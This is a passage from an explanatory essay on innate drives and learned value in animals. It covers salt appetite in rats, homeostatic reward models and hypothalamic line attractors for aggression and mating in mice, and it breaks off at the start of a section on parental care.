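A growing brain can therefore develop another way to regulate how much a mouse eats, but it does not fully replace the cells' role in learning where to eat. Weaker motivation could explain some of the missed pellets, since a mouse that cares less about food has less reason to check the right holes. Still, an innate drive seems more robust than the adult experiments suggest, because mice can grow up eating normal amounts without most of the small group of neurons that hunger normally depends on.

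## Salt appetite: valuing something in a state never experienced before

To find out whether an animal stores a cue's value or calculates it from its current need, researchers have to test the animal when it has a need it has never felt before. They can do this with salt, because laboratory food contains plenty of sodium and a rat can live for months without running short of it.

### A disgusting lever becomes attractive

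In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats with three metal levers. After one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The squirts came whatever the rat did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

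After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers generally.

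None of the rats had tasted the strong salt water while sodium-deficient. When the researchers resumed the squirts later that day, the rats made the tongue and paw movements that signal liking 40 times as often as before, and showed fewer than half as many signs of disgust. Five days after the test, with their sodium restored, the rats largely lost interest in the salt lever, even though the last squirts to follow it had been pleasant.

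Robinson and Berridge also tested 21 other rats, split among four conditions, for a protein that marks recently active neurons. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area was highest when a salt-deficient rat saw the salt lever. Deficiency alone had a smaller effect in the accumbens and no significant effect in the ventral tegmental area.

### Why a stored value fails

Suppose the squirt is worth −5 to a rat with enough sodium and +8 to a deficient one. After training, a temporal-difference learner has stored a value of about −5 for the lever. The injection does not change that number, so the learner should avoid the lever the next day.

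If the lever is presented without a squirt, the first prediction error is 0 − (−5) = 5. A learner that corrects half the error each time raises the lever's value from −5 to −2.5, then to −1.25. The value approaches zero but never becomes positive. If the squirts resume instead, the value rises from −5 to 1.5, then to 4.75, but only after the learner tastes the salt.

If the learner's inputs include the rat's internal state, it can store a separate value for "lever while deficient", but the rat has no experience from which to learn that value. It might still generalize from something similar. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes notes that ordinary feed is slightly salty and that the rats may occasionally have been a little short of sodium. He considers generalization from that experience less likely than an innate explanation, but worth checking. The rats would have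 had to generalize from faintly salty feed to a brine that had disgusted them at least 50 times.

### The neurons behind salt appetite

When the body runs low on sodium, levels of the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II rise. HSD2 neurons, named after an enzyme they make, are one group of cells that responds to the shortage. They are in the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the medulla, and become active gradually. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* describes an experiment in which about 35% of them were active after rats had spent six days on a low-sodium diet. Two hours of access to salt water reversed the activation.

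HSD2 neurons excite a second group of neurons in the pre-locus coeruleus, an area of the pons. Lee, Augustine and colleagues (2019), in *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite*, identified these cells by the gene *Pdyn*. When they activated the cells with light, mice with plenty of sodium drank salt water they would normally avoid and licked rock salt. Silencing the cells in sodium-deficient mice reduced salt intake. The mice consumed salt only while the light was on, whereas stimulating AgRP neurons causes hunger that outlasts the stimulation. The mice also disliked having the *Pdyn* cells stimulated and pressed a lever to pause it.

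Tasting salt quiets the *Pdyn* neurons almost at once. One second of drinking salt water suppressed them for several minutes, while plain water, an empty spout and a potassium salt did not. A drug that blocks the tongue's sodium receptor eliminated the suppression. Salt delivered directly into the stomach did not quiet the neurons and took about two hours to reduce the animals' salt intake by 41%. The brain therefore uses the taste as a sign that sodium is coming, long before the body absorbs it.

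Researchers disagree about whether HSD2 neurons can produce salt appetite by themselves, and *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure* cites evidence that they also need angiotensin II. According to *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons*, a separate population in the forebrain makes strong salt less aversive, while the *Pdyn* neurons make sodium more appealing. The change from disgust to desire may therefore combine these two effects.

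*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt pushed rats' dopamine neurons below their resting activity when the animals had enough sodium. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks of activity larger than those the researchers had seen for sugar. The reward from salt can evidently change sign, which leaves the question of how that change affects a rat's response to a lever.

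### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body's needs. They describe the internal state as a list of quantities $h_i$, such as glucose or temperature, each with a set point $h_i^*$. Drive is a measure of distance from the set points,

$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n},$$

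where $m$ and $n$ control its shape. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

$$r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1}).$$

Take a single quantity with a set point of 10 and let $D=(10-h)^2$.

| Change in $h$ | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| 6 to 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 to 6 | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same two units give more reward to an animal with a larger deficit, and they become a punishment once the animal has enough. Going from 6 to 8 and back earns 12 − 12 = 0 in total. If the rule rewarded gains but did not penalize losses, every round trip would earn 12, and a learner could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly depleting and refilling itself, much as the boat-racing program circled for power-ups.

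Keramati and Gutkin prove that, under certain assumptions, maximizing this reward is the same as staying close to the set point. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, adding up the discounted rewards along a path and regrouping the terms gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1}).$$

Because the starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, the only way to increase the left side when $\gamma$ is below 1 is to reduce the discounted sum of later drives. With $\gamma=0.9$, an animal that starts at 6, goes straight to the set point of 10 and stays there earns a total discounted reward of 16. One that moves to 8 and stays there earns 12, and one that alternates between 8 and 6 forever earns about 6.3. The alternating animal earns something because each loss comes after a gain and is discounted more.

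Without discounting, an animal's total reward depends only on its starting and ending states, so one that nearly starves on its way to the set point gets as much reward as one that goes there directly. Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason animals discount future rewards.

The proof assumes that $\gamma$ is below 1 and compares only paths that end at the set point. It also concerns the best possible behavior, which a real learner may not find. "Stability" here means a small discounted sum of deviations, so a disaster far enough in the future counts for little. The theory covers only quantities that the body regulates, leaving social rewards and novelty as an open problem.

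The model also assumes that the animal correctly estimates what an outcome will do to its body. A rat can't wait for digestion before learning that food is good, so in the model it estimates the benefit from taste. This explains why saccharin is rewarding, and why thirsty animals in one older experiment learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered to the stomach. A very tasty food can also carry a bonus $T$ unrelated to need. If each portion adds $K=2$ units and $T=4$, the animal overeats as if its set point had moved from 10 to $10+T/(2K)=11$.

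Salt appetite partly fits the model. Taste provides the early estimate, but in the model satiety depends on what the body receives. Lee and colleagues found that tasting salt reduces the appetite within minutes, while salt in the stomach has little effect at first.

The formula gives the squirt the right sign in both states, but it does not by itself explain why the rats approached the lever. A learner with this reward function could store a negative value for the lever during training and still avoid it on the test day.

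### Predicting the taste and weighting it by need

The learner can solve this by storing a prediction of saltiness in place of a prediction of overall reward. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate value $V_i$ for each basic type of reward, such as food or water. Each value has its own temporal-difference error, and the brain combines them using weights $m_i$ that reflect current need:

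$$V(x)=\sum_i m_i V_i(x).$$

We can model the salt experiment with a channel that receives an input of 1 whenever the rat tastes salt, whether or not it likes the taste. After training, the channel outputs about 1 when the salt lever appears. An innate rule sets the weight on saltiness to −5 when the rat has enough sodium and +8 when it doesn't. Sweetness has a constant weight of +6.

| Lever | Learned prediction | Factored value, enough sodium | Factored value, first test while deficient | Cached value, first test while deficient |
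|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | saltiness 1 | −5 | +8 | −5 |
| Sugar | sweetness 1 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Third | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A "cached" value is a stored total like the one in the temporal-difference example. The factored learner reproduces the rats' behavior without any new learning and also explains why the salt lever loses its appeal once sodium returns to normal. The rat's knowledge of what follows the lever stays the same throughout.

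This separation lets one innate rule work in animals with very different world models. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that once chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of smoke back to the mountain. A rat learns that a lever predicts salt, and an elephant learns that smoke does. The genome can't specify either cue, but it can use signals from the tongue's sodium receptors to train a learning circuit, and connect that circuit's output to the cells that track sodium need. The output then means "salt is coming" in every animal, whatever cortical activity produces it. This partly answers the grounding problem for quantities that an animal can sense innately, and Byrnes's short-term predictors extend the same idea.

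Machine learning has a close relative called successor features. The designer or the system picks a set of features $\phi$ that describe each situation. The agent learns $\psi(x)$, the discounted total of each feature that it expects from situation $x$ onward. If reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r=w\cdot\phi$, then

$$V(x)=w\cdot\psi(x),$$

and changing the weights $w$ immediately changes every value. The salt prediction is one component of $\psi$, and its need-dependent weight is one component of $w$. The important difference is where the features come from. If an artificial agent learns its own features, feature 12 may represent saltiness in one training run and brightness in another, so nobody can fix a sensible weight for it in advance. An innate weight requires a feature whose meaning is also fixed.

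An older method, the successor representation, predicts how often the agent will visit each state. It can evaluate any reward function defined over those states, but it needs more memory. On a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while three separate value functions need 108. Millidge and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as the successor representation in their tests. However, their method can only revalue combinations of rewards it already tracks.

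A further limit is that the learned predictions describe what follows if the animal keeps behaving as it did while learning. This made no difference in the salt experiment, because the squirt came whatever the rat did. But a well-nourished rat that always turns away from a salty puddle may learn that the path to the puddle leads to no salt, and the new weight on salt would then not make the path more attractive. Another limit is that the weights depend on current need, which is a poor guide to preparing for a need the animal doesn't have yet.

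The neural evidence for separate channels is thin. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that some responded more to cues for food and others to cues for juice. Mamaligas and colleagues imaged dopamine neurons in mice and found that most responded to tones for both food and water. This overlap does not rule out one version of the model, which allows neurons to carry mixtures of errors.

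### Other explanations of the salt result

Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats used a world model. They point out that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted *saltiness*, since a general expectation of something unpleasant would have kept them away. In Pavlovian learning, a cue comes to trigger a response because it predicts an outcome, whether or not the response achieves anything. Many theories had explained this kind of learning by stored values alone.

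Ordinary planning is not enough either, because a rat that imagines the squirt will recall only unpleasant experiences of salt. Its brain has to give the imagined taste a new value based on the body's current state. The simplest mechanism that Dayan and Berridge consider is Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a cue partly activates the brain areas that the outcome itself would activate. Circuits that evaluate the taste of salt could then respond to the lever. Consistent with this, the lever alone produced signs of liking in more than 80% of the deficient rats. This account is hard to distinguish from a factored value, because both combine a learned prediction of saltiness with an innate response to it.

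Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, offer a formula for the change. Leaving out later rewards, a cue's motivational pull is

$$\tilde V = r+\log\kappa,$$

where $r$ is the learned value and $\kappa$ reflects the current state of the brain. When $\kappa=1$, the learned value stays as it is. Turning −5 into +8 requires $\log\kappa=13$. Multiplying −5 by any positive number would leave it negative, so the model needs the addition. But adding 13 to the sugar lever's value of 6 would make it 19, and the rats' interest in the sugar lever did not rise. The boost has to apply only to cues for salt, so this model also requires the brain to represent what each cue predicts.

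Keramati and Gutkin object that the formula cannot explain preparation for future needs. Rats that repeatedly receive alcohol after a cue learn to raise their body temperature when the cue appears, before the alcohol cools them. Their temperature is still normal at that moment, so $\kappa$ should be 1. The same objection applies to a factored value whose weights depend only on present need.

An earlier model by Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock (2008) combined learned predictions with bodily state. Its simulated amygdala and lateral hypothalamus together calculate the current value of the outcome a cue predicts. Keramati and Gutkin class it with models in which reward is proportional to deprivation. In such a model, food has no value to a full animal, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's own formula penalizes overshooting the set point. A model of salt appetite must give salt a negative value when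 the animal has enough of it.

The value of food can also change without new learning. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports that a food cue triggered less dopamine release in rats that had just eaten their fill, before they had experienced the cue and the food together in that state. But those rats had presumably been full before, so they could have learned earlier how valuable food is when they are full.

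### When an animal has to taste first

Animals often fail to make this kind of inference. Byrnes contrasts the salt result with experiments on "incentive learning" by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water is better for thirst. Rats that had received both rewards while thirsty before training strongly preferred the lever.

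Researchers can easily overlook an animal's earlier experience. When the sugar water was more dilute, rats chose correctly without special preparation. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

Whether an action changes immediately with hunger also depends on how close it is to the outcome. In a 1992 experiment, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever and then open a flap to reach food. When he tested them full, they rarely went through the flap but kept pressing the lever. Lever pressing changed only after new experience.

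Byrnes explains this pattern with two learned signals. The first predicts specific bodily events, such as an imminent salty taste, and fades quickly when a few seconds or extra steps come before the outcome. The second predicts how good a plan is overall. It extends further back in time, but it is a cached value that has to be relearned when needs change. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came the moment it retracted, so the specific prediction could reach the innate circuits.

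Results with salt itself support the idea that the arrangement of the task matters. In 1983, Dickinson and a colleague gave one group of rats salt water for pressing a lever and plain water for free, and did the reverse for another group. Once the rats were salt-deficient, both groups pressed the disconnected lever equally often, though rats pressed more if they had tasted more salt water during training. Byrnes suggests that the cage predicted salt and made the rats generally eager, without making the lever more valuable to those that had earned salt with it.

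Long training can have a similar effect. Dayan and Berridge describe animals that keep working for a food after it has become associated with illness. The usual explanation is that the action has become a habit driven by a cached value. They propose that the animal might instead still predict the outcome, but only vaguely, as "something tasty". Changing the value of one particular food would then not affect the prediction. In either case, an innate rule can revalue an outcome only if the learned prediction still specifies it.

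## Fighting and mating: persistent drives released by a target

An innate circuit can recognize salt easily because receptors on the tongue identify it. It is harder for a male mouse to tell whether another mouse is a rival to attack or a female to court. He does so largely by pheromones. But once the neurons that drive fighting or mating are active, a much cruder target is enough to release the behavior.

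### What a stimulated mouse will attack

In the 1930s, Walter Hess provoked aggression by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, and later researchers did the same in several species. The method failed in mice, so in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011), Lin, Boyle and colleagues used light to stimulate the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl). The VMHvl has only about 10,000 neurons, according to NYU Langone Health's *The Circuitry of Sex & Aggression*.

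The light had little visible effect on a male that was alone, but a male with another mouse often attacked within four or five seconds. Of 16 males, 11 attacked females or castrated males, which male mice rarely attack without the light. Six of ten attacked an anaesthetized mouse that lay still, and all ten attacked when the researchers moved it. Two of eight attacked an inflated glove when it was still, and six attacked when it moved.

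Attacks triggered by stimulating these neurons therefore require a target, preferably a moving one, but it doesn't have to be a rival or even a mouse. The type of target still has some influence. Weak light made males attack castrated males more readily than females, and when the light went off they stopped attacking females sooner.

Natural fighting also depends on these neurons. When Lin and colleagues silenced them, males took longer to attack and fought for less time, and a quarter never attacked. The same males mounted females as usual.

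Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons*, stimulated the VMHvl neurons that express *Esr1*, a gene for an estrogen receptor. Weak stimulation made male mice sniff another mouse closely and then, if the stimulation continued, mount it, whether it was male or female. Strong stimulation made them attack.

Researchers disagree about what the mounting means. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* suggests that lower activity in these neurons may switch a male from fighting to copulation. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, interpret the behavior as dominance mounting, a mild form of aggression. On their reading, stronger stimulation increases a single drive.

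### How a network can hold a level

Fights come in bursts, and in the recordings Nair and colleagues analyzed, the average attack lasted about five seconds. A male that lost his aggression between attacks would have to build it up again each time, so it would help if the brain could hold a level of aggression for a minute or more.

To look for such a level, the researchers took recordings of many neurons at once and summarized them as seven or eight numbers that change over time. They then fitted a rule of the form

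$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+\text{input}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers, and the matrix $A$ determines how much of the current activity carries over to the next moment. The full model switches between several such matrices during an encounter, but one is enough to show the principle.

Suppose $x$ is a single number, so that $A$ is just a multiplier $\lambda$. After $n$ steps without input, a fraction $\lambda^n$ of the activity remains. A larger matrix has several such multipliers, called eigenvalues, each of which governs a particular pattern of activity. If each step lasts $\Delta t$, the time constant is

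$$\tau=\frac{\Delta t}{|\ln|\lambda||},$$

which is the time activity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting level. The table uses steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Left after 1 second | Left after 20 seconds | Left after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 1 second | 35% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | about 10 seconds | 90% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | about 100 seconds | 99% | 82% | 55% |
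| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A line attractor appears when one eigenvalue is very close to 1 and the others are clearly smaller. Disturbances to the fast patterns die out, while the slow pattern stays near whatever level it has reached. In a plot of all the network's possible states, activity converges on a line and then hardly moves along it. In The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, David Anderson, the Caltech biologist who led much of this work, compares the line to a gully in a hilly landscape. In a real network the slow pattern also decays, so activity slowly slides back down the gully.

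### Evidence from fighting mice

Nair and colleagues found one slow pattern of activity in the VMHvl, with an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds. About 20% of the *Esr1* neurons contributed to it. They fitted their model without labels for the animals' behavior, then compared the model with the behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, the slow pattern averaged 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. It stayed high through the pauses and took tens of seconds to fade after the researchers removed the other mouse.

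In some sessions, the researchers then put in a second male. His arrival briefly disturbed the activity, which soon returned to nearly the same point on the line. The resident seems to have begun the second encounter with some aggression left over from the first.

The pattern also decayed more slowly in more aggressive males. Across 14 mice, differences in its time constant accounted for 77% of the variation in time spent attacking. The evidence for a steady climb from sniffing to attack comes from only six of these mice. Five others attacked without sniffing or mounting first, and three never attacked.

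A model fitted to recordings cannot establish that the VMHvl itself holds the level, because another brain region could be sending it a slowly changing signal. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this by stimulating individual neurons with a laser while imaging the surrounding cells. The method requires holding the mouse's head still, so the mice could not fight and watched other males fight instead. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons behind the slow pattern were the same whether the animal fought or watched.

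After removing the fighters, the researchers stimulated five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow pattern, in two-second bursts with 20 seconds between them. The model predicts that the bursts will add up. If each burst adds 1 unit and the eigenvalue is 0.999, 0.82 of the first unit remains when the second burst arrives, so the level rises to 1.82. It then falls to 1.49 before the third burst raises it to 2.49. With an eigenvalue of 0.90, each burst would fade completely before the next. Activity in the mice did climb from burst to burst, leveling off after the third.

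Stimulating five neurons that belonged to a fast pattern moved activity away from the line only briefly before it returned to about where it had been. When the researchers raised the level with the slow neurons and then stimulated the fast ones, activity returned to the raised level instead of the original baseline. This is good evidence that the network can hold many levels.

The neurons that produce the slow pattern also excited one another. In about 36% of the tested pairs, the influence was stronger than any measured from a slow neuron onto a fast one. The pattern decayed more slowly in mice where these influences were stronger, but it did not build up faster. The buildup may therefore depend on signals from outside the VMHvl.

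Vinograd and colleagues then simulated the network and found that ordinary fast excitation could not produce such long time constants with connections that dense. The simulation needed chemical signals that last about 20 seconds, along with fast inhibition to prevent runaway activity. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues provide evidence for such signals. They used gene editing to disrupt the oxytocin and vasopressin receptors in the *Esr1* neurons of adult mice. The line attractor disappeared and the mice attacked less, although the neurons' overall activity and their responses to particular mice and behaviors fell only slightly.

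The gene-editing experiment is the best evidence that the persistence matters for fighting, since stimulating the slow neurons in head-fixed mice produced no overt change in behavior. It isn't conclusive, because losing the receptors could reduce aggression in other ways. But it fits the findings on hunger, where the slow-acting peptide NPY keeps a mouse eating long after AgRP neurons stop firing. The use of slow peptides to make a drive outlast its trigger may have evolved more than once.

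### Female mating

Females have a similar mechanism for mating. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, recorded VMHvl neurons that control whether a female accepts a male. One pattern of activity in these neurons had an average time constant of about 111 seconds. It rose with repeated contact, peaked just before the male ejaculated and fell immediately afterward.

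To test whether the female's slow pattern of activity needed constant contact with the male, the researchers activated neurons in his hypothalamus that put him in a defensive state. He stopped mating for one to five minutes, and the female's activity stayed high during the pause.

The slow activity built up only on days when the females were in heat, which happens every four or five days. Males also mounted them on unreceptive days, so mating contact alone was not enough to produce it. The longest time constant in the model was nearly four times the second longest on receptive days, but the two were about equal on unreceptive days. Removing the ovaries abolished the attractor, and hormone injections restored it.

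The attractor also tracked how receptive a female was. Across 50 trials, activity in the slow pattern accounted for 62% of the variation in how much time females spent accepting the male. The average activity of all the recorded neurons did not predict this at all. Within days, hormones can evidently change how long a drive lasts, without the animal having to learn a new objective.

### Touch releases mounting

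The VMHvl results explain how a drive can persist, but not how it is directed at a target at the right moment. The best evidence on that comes from male mating, which depends on neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) used light to activate inhibitory preoptic neurons that express *Esr1*. A male then sang ultrasonic courtship songs even when he was alone. He mounted only when there was something to mount, which could be a female, another male, a ball or a toy mouse.

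Males needed touch on the face to mount. They still mounted in the dark or after losing their whiskers, but not when their faces were numbed. They also failed to mount if the stimulating light went off during their approach, before they made contact. This brief effect of stimulation is consistent with the recordings of Nair and colleagues, who found no line attractor in the preoptic area.

To find where touch and sexual drive come together, Salay and colleagues held male mice still and used a robotic arm to bring objects to their faces. They recorded 2,300 neurons in nine regions of the midbrain and thalamus, sometimes activating the preoptic neurons at the same time. In the subparafascicular nucleus, a small part of the thalamus, about 40% of neurons fired more when touch and drive coincided than with either alone, compared with about 5 to 15% in the other regions.

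In most of these cells, the drive and touch together increased firing by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the drive alone added 3 spikes per second and touch alone added 5, for example, the two together would add more than 8. The wiring helps explain this. Inhibitory neurons within the nucleus normally restrain the cells that respond to touch. The preoptic neurons inhibit these inhibitory neurons, so touch signals from the face, relayed through the brainstem, can excite the cells much more strongly.

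Most of these thalamic cells carry the gene *Pth2*, so the researchers could control them selectively. They silenced the cells in seven males and gave each a receptive female. The males still showed sexual interest, singing and investigating as much as usual, but only one mounted and none achieved penetration. All seven control males mounted and achieved penetration.

Activating the *Pth2* cells as a male approached a female made him more likely to reach for her or mount her. It never made males mount an object, and it worked only in males that had already mounted without stimulation. The cells thus seem to release mounting only when the drive is already present. Immediately after ejaculation, they responded less to the same female than they had before.

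In freely moving males, the *Pth2* cells responded about eight times as strongly to contact with a female as to contact with an object. But in head-fixed males, many cells in this nucleus responded similarly to a ball and to an anaesthetized mouse of either sex. Much of the preference for females probably comes from the preoptic drive, which Salay and colleagues think pheromones normally raise. A female's smell marks her as female before she touches the male's face, so the circuit does not need a detailed template of a mate.

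This resembles the hunger circuit that moves a mouse's jaw whether or not there is food in front of it. Each part uses a simple test, and together the tests usually pick out the right target. They fail when an experimenter raises the drive directly and presents a ball, because the final step does not reliably reject it.

### How experience changes the circuit

Fighting and mating are innate, but the circuits behind them change with experience. The responses of a male's VMHvl neurons to males and to females become more distinct as he gains social and sexual experience, according to imaging by Remedios and colleagues (2017) that Nair and colleagues cite. Mice that win several fights also become more aggressive. Nair and colleagues attribute this to a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons in the VMHvl, called long-term potentiation.

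Experience may also explain some differences between individuals. Around 20 to 25% of males from the strain used in these studies show no aggression toward an intruder, though they are genetically almost identical to the males that do. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that experience, or lasting changes in how genes are switched on, could alter the connections that make the attractor stable.

Krzywkowski, Penna and Gross (2020), in *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus*, found that neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of mice became active when another, threatening mouse was present, and also in a chamber where they had previously lost a fight. When the mice could move between that chamber and their home, the neurons' firing predicted where they were.

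Becoming more aggressive after winning is compatible with a fixed objective, since winning could change a single setting that the genome provides for. A response to one particular chamber is harder to reconcile with a fixed objective, because no gene could specify the chamber. But the memory of the chamber could be stored outside the hypothalamus. In Byrnes's theory, a short-term predictor in the learning subsystem could learn that the chamber predicts danger and send that prediction to the hypothalamus. Recordings of hypothalamic activity cannot distinguish this from a memory stored in the hypothalamus itself.

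The sharpening distinction between males and females is harder to classify. Pheromones could provide an innate teaching signal that improves a cruder initial response, but then the animal would learn part of what makes a male a rival. In that case, the innate objective would consist of a rough initial definition of a rival and a rule for refining it.

### Does each behavior have its own cell type?

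Recordings complicate the idea that one type of neuron produces one behavior, which the stimulation experiments seem to support. Nair and colleagues found that most VMHvl *Esr1* neurons responded mainly to males or mainly to females, and very few were specific to attack. But in the preoptic area, many neurons were active only during a particular action, such as mounting.

In *Distributed representations of innate behaviors in the hypothalamus*, Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues recorded neurons in about twenty hypothalamic regions while mice interacted socially or faced threats. Separate groups of neurons represented social behavior and fear, but each group spanned several neighboring regions. Most neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to a combination of behaviors. Another version of the preprint, *Anatomically distributed neural representations of instincts in the hypothalamus*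 (2023), emphasizes location more and reports that individual groups were strongly concentrated in particular areas.

Both kinds of result can hold, because cells that drive a behavior together need not each be specific to it. Consider three imaginary neurons, with these firing rates in spikes per second:

| | Sniffing | Mounting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
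| Cell 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 10 |

None of these cells is specific to attack. Cell 1 fires equally during sniffing and attack, cell 2 fires most during mounting, and cell 3 fires equally during mounting and attack. But suppose another circuit adds up their firing rates and triggers mounting when the total passes 6 spikes per second and attack when it passes 9. If light adds 1 spike per second to each cell while the mouse is sniffing, the total rises from 4 to 7 and the mouse mounts. If the light adds 2, the total rises to 10 and the mouse attacks. An experimenter who only stimulated the cells might conclude that all three were attack neurons.

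The real circuit is more complicated, but the example reproduces the main result of the 2014 stimulation experiments. The example also requires a circuit that responds to the total. Researchers have not yet found the neurons that respond to the VMHvl's slow pattern, but Anderson told The Transmitter that they must exist and that finding them is a priority.

A region can also be active during a behavior without causing it. An attack changes what a mouse smells, feels and does, and signals about these changes could reach much of the hypothalamus. Stimulation experiments identify causes better, but the *Esr1* neurons of the VMHvl include six or seven types with different patterns of gene activity, and it is unclear whether any one type produces the slow pattern.

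Some hypothalamic neurons do divide up by behavior. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* (Altafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded 1,349 neurons in the lateral hypothalamus of four mice and found seven groups, each made up of cells with similar activity. Four groups fired at successive stages of a meal, one fired throughout it, and the other two were most active during social contact or exploration of a new object.

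So the genome does not need a separate cell type for every action. It can specify a population of neurons, the signals they receive and the circuits that respond to them, while the level of a drive depends on the neurons' combined activity. This is compatible with a genetically specified reward function, but it makes a drive harder to identify by looking for a gene or a labeled neuron. The most direct evidence for a drive may be how a population's activity changes over time, which Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) propose to study in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*.

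### When drives compete

A male that attacks a female while trying to mate with her will leave few descendants. Lin and colleagues found that mating suppresses attack, even when an experimenter is stimulating the VMHvl with light. Before mounting, the light made males attack females in over 80% of trials. During penetration, the same light often had no effect, though four times as much light still provoked an attack in five of seven males. Between bouts of penetration, it triggered attacks in 30% of trials, and after ejaculation it was as effective as before mounting.

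Suppression was more common among neurons that responded selectively to males. Of 18 such neurons in the VMHvl, 14 fell below their resting activity in the presence of a female. Only two of the ten female-selective neurons did so in the presence of a male.

The preoptic area may contribute to this suppression. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes connections in both directions between the preoptic area and the VMHvl. About 85% of preoptic neurons are inhibitory. Active mating neurons could therefore suppress the neurons for fighting. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the competition starts within the VMHvl or in regions that send signals to it.

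A choice between drives also has to last long enough to be useful. A mouse that is equally hungry and thirsty would waste time if it switched between food and water after every mouthful. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* reports that mice with both needs tend to persist with one choice, though which one they choose is somewhat random. Neural activity shifted in a coordinated way across many regions, from the cortex to the midbrain, so the hypothalamus does not seem to make the decision alone. Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation*, likewise argue that the brain resolves such conflicts partly in local circuits and partly through several layers of control.

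One drive can also change how long another lasts. The Transmitter describes a preprint from Anderson's group in which moderately hungry mice attacked intruders sooner than well-fed mice. The hungry mice's VMHvl activity entered the line attractor faster and moved along it more slowly. In starving mice, aggression fell and the attractor disappeared. Anderson thinks this makes evolutionary sense because a starving animal cannot spare its remaining energy for a fight.

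## Parental care and the need for company

The preoptic area, which drives mating in male mice, also contains neurons that make mice look after pups. Parental care is harder to explain with a fixed objective than hunger is, because the same mouse can respond to pups in opposite ways at different times. A male laboratory mouse that has never mated will usually attack a pup. A few weeks after mating, the same male will groom pups, carry them back to the nest and crouch over them.

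### Galanin neurons

Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, tested males at different times after mating. Males attacked pups in the first two days and at 10 to 12 days. By 17 to 20 days, just before their own litters were due, they had stopped attacking, and half of them cared for pups. At 25 to 27 days, all of them cared for pups.

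The researchers then looked for a marker of recent activity in the brains of mice that had just cared for pups. In the medial preoptic area (MPOA), between 33 and 44% of the active cells made the peptide galanin. The share was highest in mothers and lowest in fathers. Mating activated a largely different set of cells.

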